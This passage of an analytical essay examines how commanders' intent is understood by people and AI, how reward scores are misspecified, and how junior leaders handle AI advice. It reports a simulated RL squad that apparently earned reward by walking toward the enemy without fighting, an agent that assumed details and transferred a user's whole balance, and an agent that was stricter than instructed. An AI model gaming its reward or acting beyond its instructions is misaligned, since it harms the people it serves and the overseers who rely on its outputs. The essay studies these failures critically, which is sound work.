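Later experiments mostly used quizzes. In a trial at an Australian headquarters exercise in 2000, commanders read one-sentence situations and ranked four possible responses by how well each suited the commander's intent. In one case, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with each other but not with their superior, as Stewart recounts in a review for Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). If those three had compared answers, they would have become more certain of the wrong one. Agreement between neighbouring units is therefore poor evidence that they have understood the commander.

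In February 2004 a multinational headquarters, with its staff spread over several countries, spent two weeks planning an imaginary campaign. The commander briefed the staff by computer, with no discussion. *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (Farrell, 2004) reports that the staff got about 70% right on 24 true-or-false questions about the commander's intent, which the researchers had designed with the commander. Guessing would give 50%, so if people guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, the staff knew only about 40% of the answers.

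The senior officers in the command group did not seem to notice this. They rated the staff's actions as highly consistent with the commander's intent, while the operations staff often rated their colleagues' consistency at 50% or lower. Stewart also reviews another analysis of the same trial, which found that staff in non-English-speaking countries scored significantly worse on the quiz but were just as confident in their answers.

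Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, used a similar quiz to test whether better communications help. Two groups, mostly from Singapore's armed forces, ran a simulated peace-enforcement mission. The first had text chat, email and meetings in person. The second also had video conferencing, internet calls, and shared maps and documents. The second group did much worse, though the researchers had expected it to do better. They measured how well participants could tell true statements from false ones using sensitivity, or *d′*, where zero means no ability to do so. The first group averaged 1.35 and the second 0.49. For a person with no bias towards answering "true" or "false", these values correspond to about 75% and 60% correct. The two groups were equally confident.

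This does not show that the advanced tools did harm, because the groups also differed in other ways. About two-thirds of the first group had served in peace operations before, compared with fewer than a fifth of respondents in the second. The first group's commander also had a stronger presence and made one officer responsible for making sure everyone understood the intent. These differences evidently outweighed the second group's much better network, which is a reason to doubt that a better network alone will ensure that subordinates understand the intent.

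Training gives more hopeful results. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) reports a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Leaders described a situation, asked "what if" questions, and then discussed why each answer did or did not fit their intent. After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire had moved significantly closer to their leader's, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

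The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from answering similar questions twice, and nobody checked whether it lasted or carried over into tactical decisions. Many of the teams were also made up of captains on a course, with a randomly chosen leader. Still, if an hour of explicit discussion can bring near-strangers closer in their understanding while 21 months of ordinary service makes no visible difference, the discussion is probably what matters.

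### Can a language model interpret intent?

When a captain asks an AI assistant for a plan, the software also has to interpret the commander's intent. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on language models re-conceptualise that intent as they work, and that what they have stored in memory can change the context in which they interpret the next instruction. The paper considers this risk probably impossible to remove. The argument is plausible, but human subordinates also reinterpret what they are told, and Shattuck's results suggest that they often do it badly. The useful comparison is between a captain working alone and a captain using the software, and nobody seems to have made it.

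There appears to be no published test in which a commander judged whether a language model understood an intent statement as the commander meant it. The nearest military test is in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), which gave four small models ten "mission intent" commands for a network of sensors and robotic agents guarding a site. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, succeeded on all ten, while Qwen failed every command in three of the five categories. Some models sent several agents to the east gate and left other gates uncovered, a decision that looks reasonable if one considers only the east gate. However, the models were scored on whether they met set requirements, and Gemma-2B's perfect score suggests that the test measured rule-following more than understanding of purpose. Ten commands is also a very small sample.

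Missing information makes the task harder for a model, as it does for a captain. Li and colleagues also hid part of the information in each of their tactical scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 with everything visible to 0.74 with 40% hidden and 0.52 with 60% hidden. The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. When reports contradicted each other, they tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other. Some of Shattuck's captains made the opposite mistake and waited for certainty. Waiting can lose a battle, though a battalion commander can at least notice that a company has stopped.

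Civilian tests show the same tendency to fill gaps. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running on GPT-4.1 received an ambiguous instruction to transfer money, assumed both the amount and the account, and sent the entire balance of $2,350. But a clear purpose can greatly change how an agent acts. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to decide which people in a company's messy customer records it could include in a marketing campaign. When the purpose was specified, it rejected every ambiguous category of record and even excluded three people whose consent had no date, which was stricter than its instructions. The agent was capable of good judgement throughout, but its judgement decided the outcome only when somebody had specified the purpose. If the same holds for military software, the 27 statements in Klein's sample that left out the higher-level goals would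 also be poor instructions for a machine.

A proper test would not be difficult to build. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) provides half of it, a way to separate a model's response to meaning from its response to wording. The tester writes several intents, phrases each in several ways, and measures how much of the variation in the model's answers is due to the intent, how much is due to the phrasing, and how much is left over. A model that understands intent should produce clearly different plans for "hold the bridge" and "destroy the enemy", and much the same plan for five phrasings of either.

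A model could pass that test and still misunderstand every commander in the same way, so the evaluation also needs a part based on Shattuck's work. Commanders would write down the response they expect, then judge a mix of responses from captains and models without knowing which came from whom. To meet Stewart's objection, they should judge whether each response serves the intent, not whether it matches the one they expected.

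### Faster plans, same interpretation

A Royal Australian Air Force summary describes a coalition trial in which AI cut battle planning from minutes to seconds while people stayed in charge. Such a tool starts planning after a person or a machine has interpreted the commander's intent. If a captain wrongly believes that the battalion commander wants the ridge held whatever the losses, the software can offer five good plans for holding it. The captain can choose among them, but nothing in the plans will show that all five are based on a misunderstanding of the intent.

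A faster company also makes more decisions between its battalion's reviews, so a mistaken interpretation can affect more of them before anyone corrects it. The risk of a mistake is higher still when several companies have to work together. If each of four companies interprets the intent correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so only 66% of the time. At the 53% that Shattuck's battalion commanders reported, all four do so 8% of the time. A success rate that sounds good for one captain may therefore be too low for a battalion, although companies in one battalion share a commander and an order, so their errors probably coincide more often than this calculation assumes.

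The same tools could help if armies use the saved time differently. Shattuck's successful captains looked up the intent and thought about their neighbours, and software can prompt captains to do both. Farrell suggested a ticker that keeps the commander's intent, and any changes to it, visible to planners. A captain whose plan is ready in ten seconds instead of ten minutes could use one of the spare minutes to tell the battalion commander, in a sentence, what the plan is for. That would expose a wrong interpretation before the company moves, provided the communications link still works and the battalion commander has time to listen to four captains.

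## What happens when intent is turned into a score?

A captain can tell a battalion commander in one sentence what a plan is for. Software that looks for plans by trial and error can't use that sentence directly and must be given a number that rises as the plan improves. Somebody therefore has to decide how many points to add for each enemy killed and subtract for each friendly soldier killed. Armed forces sometimes set such numbers for people too, to steer hundreds of units without sending each one an order. Either kind of score can rise while the commander gets no closer to the purpose of the operation, a problem AI researchers call reward misspecification.

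### A simulated squad at Fort Irwin

The Army Cyber Institute at West Point is building AGAMOTTO, a planning tool for leaders of companies and smaller units, as part of the NGC2 programme. Corbett (2026) describes two uses for it in *AGAMOTTO*. In the first, a leader draws a route on the tablet's map and watches a simulated squad follow it. This already works for a single squad, and gives the leader rough movement times and engagement ranges. In the second, the software searches for a plan itself.

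The second use relies on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a reward for each, and gradually comes to favour those that bring the most reward. Corbett put two squads of about ten soldiers each into a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at Fort Irwin. They had small arms but no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. The software received only the friendly squad's position and the expected position of the enemy. Its task was "attack to destroy", which means making an enemy force ineffective, and Corbett started with this task because success is easy to measure. Each attempt, or episode, earned rewards as follows:

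| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed (episode ends in success) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (episode ends in failure) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| 5,000 steps reached (episode ends) | 0 |

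The numbers look reasonable. Destroying the enemy is worth 2,500 moves towards it, and losing a soldier costs slightly more than killing one earns.

Corbett trained the squad on a $4,000 to $5,000 gaming computer, like one a unit might have locally, and limited training to six hours because a platoon seldom has longer to plan. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed. All five versions of the training finished in under four hours, but none produced a squad that could do its job.

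| Version | Average reward | Enemy killed per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No squad kill or loss rewards | 2.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An engineer who picked the squad with the highest reward would have picked one that killed nobody. The only version that killed anyone came fourth out of five. Its total isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it left out some of the rewards. But if its kill and loss figures count individual soldiers, as seems likely, the missing rewards would have added only 0.20. Those figures are also very round, which suggests that they come from few episodes, so the one kill may have been luck.

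### Ten points for walking

Under the published rewards, a squad that scored 7.75 points without firing an effective shot must have earned them by moving closer. If nobody dies on either side, the 0.002 for moving closer is the only positive reward in the table. A squad that makes one decision per step and moves closer every time collects 5,000 × 0.002, or 10 points, before the episode ends. To reach 7.75, it needs to move closer 3,875 times and stand still for the rest. The bonus for exploring can't be the source, because the version without it scored higher.

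The reward is the same however small the gain in distance, so a squad earns more in total by creeping forward than by hurrying. Corbett writes that small penalties at each step encourage faster solutions, but the table has no penalty for time itself. A squad could even earn points by pacing: each step forward and back earns a net 0.0012, which adds up to 3 points over a full episode, more than the squad that killed someone received.

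This explains the high scores better than it explains the lack of fighting. The learning method discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so the remaining approach rewards are never worth more than 0.2 in total. A certain victory 100 steps away is worth 1.8, so a squad that expected to win should go and fight. But a victory 500 steps away is worth only 0.03, much less than the reward for walking on. An untrained squad that gets close will often lose, and losing brings a large penalty. The squad therefore plausibly learned to approach but never to attack, though this is an inference from the numbers.

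Corbett's own explanation is that training settled too early on a locally optimal path, one that no small change improves, and missed better plans that a human leader might have found. Both explanations could be true, since walking without fighting could be such a path, but they lead to different repairs. A better learning method will help if the squad explored too little. If the reward for approaching is too generous, though, a better method may only teach the squad to collect it more efficiently. None of the five versions changed this reward. Cutting it to a tenth and retraining would help show which repair is needed, and would take an afternoon on this computer.

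### Learning from the leader's plan

Corbett proposes a remedy that uses the first plan every leader already has. The software would treat that plan as an expert's example instead of wandering at random around a huge training area. Corbett considers two ways of doing this but has tested neither.

In generative adversarial imitation learning, one part of the software learns to distinguish the leader's moves from the simulated squad's. The squad earns a reward when its moves are mistaken for the leader's, and this reward replaces the table of points. The other method, advantage-weighted actor-critic, keeps the table. It estimates how much better each action is than the average action in the same situation, then copies the better ones more heavily. Corbett favours this method because it can improve on the leader's plan as well as imitate it.

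Either method would probably get the squad into a fight, since the leader's plan contains one. But the first copies the leader's mistakes, including any misreading of the commander's intent, which Shattuck found so often among captains. The second still depends on the points. Neither includes the reason for the attack. If the battalion commander wants the enemy squad destroyed because it threatens a road, frightening it off might do just as well and would kill fewer people on both sides, but the table gives no points for that.

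### Ukraine's price list

Ukraine has turned priorities into points for real units through a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus. The scheme is an incentive for people and does not involve AI advice. Crews and their commanders choose the targets, and the points they earn determine how much extra equipment they can order.

The scheme began as a pilot in August 2024. To claim a strike, a crew normally needs one video from the attacking drone as it closes in and another from a second drone showing the result (Shevko, 2025, *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*). The unit uploads both to Delta, the military's shared map. Analysts in a Kyiv office block check the footage and decide whether the crew only hit the target or destroyed it (BBC, *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*). They review thousands of claims a day.

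Units spend their points through Brave1 Market, a government website that sells drones, ground robots and jammers. They order directly from the manufacturer and the state pays. In June 2025, one captain had been waiting since January for drones her unit had earned. By spring 2026, the average wait was about ten days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* (2026).

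The scheme is now very large. *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that it tracked 820,000 targets hit in 2025, including 29,000 pieces of heavy armour and 32,000 drones. In the early months of 2026, units ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnia and received more than 181,000 items (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*, 2026). More than 400 units placed orders worth $1 billion in the market's first year (Laichter, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, 2026). All these figures come from the government, which is proud of the scheme.

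Officials have changed the values repeatedly:

| Target | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 2 points at the start (3 in one account) | 6 from October 2024, then 12 during 2025 |
| Infantryman captured | | Ten times a kill |
| Tank destroyed | 40 in most lists from 2025 | Secret |
| Drone operator killed | 3.2 in June 2025, according to one officer | Twice an infantryman, from April 2026 |
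| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Same as a propeller-driven one | Five times as much, from December 2026 |

Firstpost reports that infantry reached 12 points in May 2025, while Laichter gives September. The ministry had classified the values by May 2026, so 12 is only the last figure a minister made public.

Such a list can strongly influence which target a crew chooses. Suppose a crew has one drone and cares only about points. With a 50% chance of killing an infantryman worth 2 points, it can expect 1 point, so it would do better to chase a 40-point tank even with only a 3% chance of destroying it. Once the infantryman is worth 12 points, the tank is the better choice only if the chance of destroying it is above 15%.

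### Did crews chase the wrong targets?

Shevko reports that in some cases drone teams went after armoured personnel carriers while Russian infantry pushed dangerously close. This is the clearest wartime example of a score producing misaligned local action, but Shevko gives no number of cases and names no unit or battle, so it is unclear whether it happened every day or a handful of times. The General Staff and leading drone commanders argued heatedly at monthly meetings, and after one meeting the value of an infantryman rose to six points.

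Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames "selfish commanders who prioritize clout over coordination" and says they are a minority. He told Shevko that his unit and a National Guard brigade had destroyed three vehicles together. Both could have claimed one of the vehicles, but each commander insisted that the other take the credit.

This defence has some merit. Points give a crew no authority to ignore an order, and a commander who sees infantry approaching can send every drone at them regardless of how many points they are worth. A crew whose own trench is about to fall would presumably defend it without points too. In mid-2025, many units also got only about a fifth of their drones through the scheme. However, the scheme gave commanders who were already selfish something to gain. Some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, and others moved drones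 from quiet parts of the front to busy ones, leaving positions exposed. A soldier whom the BBC calls Dymytro complained that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and would attack vehicles that others had already disabled.

All of this resembles the narrow companies in the model of two companies beside a road. Each unit earns points for what happens in front of it and none for closing a gap with the unit beside it.

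Many soldiers nevertheless like the scheme. Kabachynskyi, in *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*, spoke to a platoon commander who had been sceptical until fighting intensified and the old practice of sharing drones evenly could not keep up. A member of a little-known brigade said good results now brought new drones without crowdfunding. Sending scarce drones to crews that hit targets is sensible, and an even split would also have left some positions short.

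### What a score can change, and what it leaves out

A points list lets headquarters change the priorities of hundreds of units with one announcement. On 4 December 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry raised the reward for shooting down jet-powered drones without having to rewrite units' orders or choose their equipment. Laichter describes the intended advantage as letting the centre set priorities while units choose their equipment. AGAMOTTO's priorities are slower to change. Somebody can edit its table in a minute, but the squad must then train again, which took two and a half to four hours.

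Crews seem to respond when officials change the point values. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who introduced the scheme, told the BBC that officials could see motivation change when they did this. But officials usually changed the values because the fighting had changed. According to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, Russian forces pulled their vehicles back from the front and sent small groups of infantry forward instead. Crews would then have killed more infantry and fewer tanks whatever the values were, and no public study separates the effect of the scoring from the effect of the change in Russian tactics.

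Most importantly, the list leaves out what a target is doing. It gives the same value to a soldier about to enter a Ukrainian trench and a soldier resting some distance behind the front. A company commander told to hold the trench would never treat them as equal, but no national list can include that difference because it depends on the position and the minute.

The scheme also favours missions that a camera can confirm. A soldier from the 411th drone regiment told Shevko that his unit flew 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, where it could not film the proof, so the missions did not count. Sometimes the second drone is correcting artillery fire and misses the strike. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), by two U.S. Army lawyers, argues that compulsory video may encourage crews to follow the laws of war, since a reviewer can see what they attacked. The lawyers also concede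 that units might withhold doubtful footage or strike on incomplete intelligence to get the points.

A well-equipped unit also earns points, buys drones with them and earns more, while a new unit with few drones struggles to start. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that units earned 914,101 points in one month, May. A special-operations centre of the security service and the brigade known as Madyar's Birds together took 18% of the total. They may well deserve it, but Russia could attack next month in a quiet sector whose units have earned nothing this month.

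Ukraine has dealt with several of these gaps by awarding points for more activities. Units can now earn points for reconnaissance, supply runs, laying mines and evacuation, and evacuating a wounded comrade earns more than killing an enemy, according to War on the Rocks. In April 2026 the Ministry of Defence removed the distance limit on reconnaissance of Russian drone crews, which should help units that work far behind the lines. It has also added snipers, mobile air defence groups and army aviation to the system, along with a points multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, according to its *Updated e-Points system*. Each addition fills a gap but also gives crews another point value to weigh against the others.

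A score can also become a quota. In May 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, proposed a "Standard 10", under which each strike crew should hit ten Russian soldiers a month. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* (2026) puts the average at about three, against 15.2 for comparable crews in Brovdi's own force. Brovdi said a crew could reach ten in any sector. That may be true, but a crew that spends its month protecting a supply road would look like a failure by this standard, even if every truck got through. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told The Washington Post that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war, and that expanding strikes deeper behind the front was most important.

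### How the errors came to light

AGAMOTTO's rewards rose and levelled off, as they do when training succeeds. Corbett found the failure because he also counted deaths separately from the total reward. If the paper had reported only average reward, the version with the shorter time horizon would have looked like the best squad.

In Ukraine, drone commanders argued with the General Staff about how many points infantry should be worth, and the first increase came about two months after the pilot programme began. Other corrections took longer. In June 2025 the officer and drone pilot Oleksandr Karpiuk complained to Shevko that an infantryman was worth 12 points and a skilled drone operator only 3.2, although the operator was far more dangerous. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Minister* (2026) dates the change that made operators worth double to 1 April 2026, ten months later. Karpiuk also complained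 that crews no longer had a reason to hunt for Russian air defence systems. It is harder to check whether this was corrected, because the point values are now secret.

Ukrainian crews could object because they knew what the points were supposed to achieve, and until the list changed they could ignore it and forgo the points. The simulated squad had only two sets of coordinates and a reward. A lieutenant using a finished version of AGAMOTTO would notice a plan in which nobody shoots, but would find it much harder to spot one that stops 200 metres short of where it should because headquarters set the penalty for casualties slightly too high.

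Ukrainian officials say the scheme's verified strike records are already helping to train AI models. Those records cover only the strikes that crews chose to make, managed to film and decided to submit, under the values the scheme assigned to targets that month. If anyone uses the records to teach software which targets to recommend, the software could learn those values too, and announcing new ones would not change what it had learned.

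## Do junior leaders catch bad AI advice under time pressure?

When software with a badly set score proposes a plan, the lieutenant who receives it may be the last person able to stop it. Delegation assumes that the person on the spot adds judgement, but two habits can undermine that judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss something because no alert appeared (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of rejecting good advice because a machine gave it.

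A reviewer improves on the software only by being selective. Suppose a decision has two options and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The lieutenant rejects a share *c* of its wrong advice and a share *a* of its right advice. Human review then reduces the number of mistakes only if:

> *e* > *a*/(*a* + *c*)

To judge whether junior leaders improve on the software's advice, we need to know both how often they catch bad advice and how often they reject good advice. A lieutenant who rejects 70% of the bad advice and 10% of the good reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than one time in eight. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the lieutenant's review raises the error rate to 11%.

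### The Patriot shootdowns

The usual example is the U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's radar detects and identifies objects, and a computer station manages the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, Patriot's maker, describes the system as automated with a human override.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, and the object did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained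 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

The battery's crew had little information besides the symbol. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally, and that a communications problem had left the battery operating on its own. The British inquiry also faulted the criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement and the firing doctrine. A captain who has lost the link to battalion and sees a red marker on a tablet would be in much the same position as the battery's crew.

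On 2 April another battery mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Two of the 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Training evidently remained a concern in 2017, when a Breaking Defense article quoted John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, warning that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". It is less clear how far the Army changed who had authority to fire.

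The U.S. Navy has put more weight on human control with its Aegis system than the Army has with Patriot. A ship's captain decides in advance which threats Aegis may engage by itself and under what conditions. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the two systems and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can each build automation bias into an organisation, even when the technology is similar. The comparison is limited because an Aegis ship has its captain aboard, while a Patriot battery may have only junior officers at the controls.

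The Navy's approach did not prevent the opposite error. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. An instruction to trust the machine less, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have saved the airliner.

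### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Experiments can separate the two habits better than accidents can. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

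After AI advice, 20% of people with the least AI background (a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience) switched their answers, compared with 25% of those with somewhat more background and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI. But switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested.

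Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, only when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
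| Switched after advice from a well-tested source, AI or human | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from a source still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. They also considered how well the adviser had been tested, which the public hardly did, and cared little whether it was an AI or a person. Military education may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The adjustment for AI background and practice scores accounts for only part of these differences.

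Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate aversion to AI advice. The analysis was supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, which is nearly all of them. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice.

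The figures for wrong advice have the same problem, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given. But the cadets were more often right at first, so they had more chances to be misled. The main finding, that they were harder to mislead, therefore still holds and may be understated. We don't know their value of *a*, so we can't tell whether their review would improve on a good system.

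### Soldiers who doubted the machine

The largest military study, Israel's *Black Box Warfare* (July 2026), used a replica of a real targeting tool in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of its researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though news reports from Gaza describe officers approving targets within seconds.

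This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine's advice over a colleague's. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch mistakes, because an officer could trust software less than human analysts and still approve too many bad targets from both. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

An Australian experiment tested a decision closer to a soldier's own choice to fire. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from AI image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

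Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong. The trainees had room to improve. In the sharper version of the clips with a rifle or a camera, the published estimates imply that they chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera, meaning they usually shot that person. Correct labels did not measurably reduce this error. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect, but the results show no sign that the trainees trusted the labels blindly.

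The difference between these trainees and the Patriot crews may be what they could check. The trainees could see the stranger, and the cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide. Advice about a plan is harder to check by looking. If software recommends the river bank because of an estimate of enemy strength two kilometres away, a captain can't see whether the estimate is right. None of these experiments tested that kind of advice.

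### What officers say they want

Surveys on trust cover more senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes related work in which Lushenko varied nine features of imaginary military systems, such as how forces would use them and who would oversee them. Senior officers were generally sceptical of working alongside AI, and their trust depended on its technical performance, purpose and oversight.

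Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow also studied cadets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the research shows that such groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views on how forces should use and supervise it. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke distinguish "centaur" teams, in which people direct machines, from "minotaur" teams, in which machines direct people. Officers and cadets prefer centaur teams.

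That preference may not protect them. A platoon leader who always picks the tablet's first option is formally in charge of a centaur, but the platoon moves where the software suggests. What people say about their trust in AI is also weak evidence of how they would behave under fire, especially when the respondents are colonels or students.

### What a platoon leader might do differently

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of rank, workload or time pressure on how military users respond to AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds hid parts of the aircraft as well as allowing less time, so the effect of time is unclear. Civilian results conflict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which time pressure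 increased reliance on automation and another in which it decreased reliance.

Expertise probably helps people catch bad AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Three studies did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker. Experts can still be affected, however. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that in healthcare, people working with AI did slightly better when the AI performed well and could do much worse when it did not.

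Brittain-Hale and Soldaat say that in high-stakes settings, people accept demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time. The cadets' 8.3% is far lower. The two figures may measure different things, but 60% to 80% is a poor estimate of how often a trained lieutenant would accept wrong advice that can be checked at a glance.

The experiments could also understate the problem. Horowitz, Kahn and their colleagues had participants answer before seeing any advice, whereas Maven marks possible targets before the operator has looked for any. They also measured only errors of commission, so their results would not include a platoon leader who misses an unflagged machine gun while watching the alerts.

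### Remedies and the time they take

Training takes no time in battle and has the most evidence behind it, though none of that evidence is conclusive. The comparison with the public suggests that something about West Point cadets makes them harder to mislead. But the Patriot crews were also trained, and their training taught them to trust the system. Practice therefore needs to include false alarms and wrong advice, so that leaders learn when to doubt a system as well as how to use it. The warning in the Australian experiment may have made the trainees ignore correct labels as well as incorrect ones.

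Displaying uncertainty takes a second or two, but a platoon leader with ten seconds will not read a paragraph of explanation. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they knew an adviser had been well tested, so a simple note on reliability can influence people who know what testing means. In the Israeli study, more detail made soldiers more willing to accept the software's information, which helps only if the information is right. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little AI background.

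Requiring leaders to give a reason slows the decision. Research reviewed by Kahn and colleagues favours designs that make people question the advice and check it independently. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose but have not tested "narrative audits", in which commanders record their reasoning. A spoken reason might take 15 seconds, a quarter of the time the Patriot crew had. There is time for that when choosing a route, but probably not when a missile is incoming. A leader in a hurry may also repeat the software's explanation.

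A second reviewer can catch more bad advice but will also reject more good advice. If two independent reviewers each perform like the lieutenant in the first example and either can veto the advice, they let through 9% of the bad advice, down from 30%, but reject 19% of the good advice, up from 10%. The benefit shrinks if both read the same screen and disappears if the link to the second reviewer is down.

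Confirmation prompts are quicker, but operators easily come to accept them by reflex. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with obscure error messages and asked operators to press a key to continue. Operators pressed the key dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. Modern War Institute's *Designing lethal decisions* argues that last-moment overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because that is when time is shortest. If so, a force should save the extra checks for decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, and do most of its testing before the battle.

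### Losing the judgement that does the checking

A lieutenant learns to judge ground, timing and the enemy by making decisions and seeing what happens. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that deferring to AI erodes this practice. They draw on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought experience developed a commander's *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Dobos and colleagues describe a related concern, moral deskilling, in which soldiers who let software settle ethical questions become worse at settling them alone.

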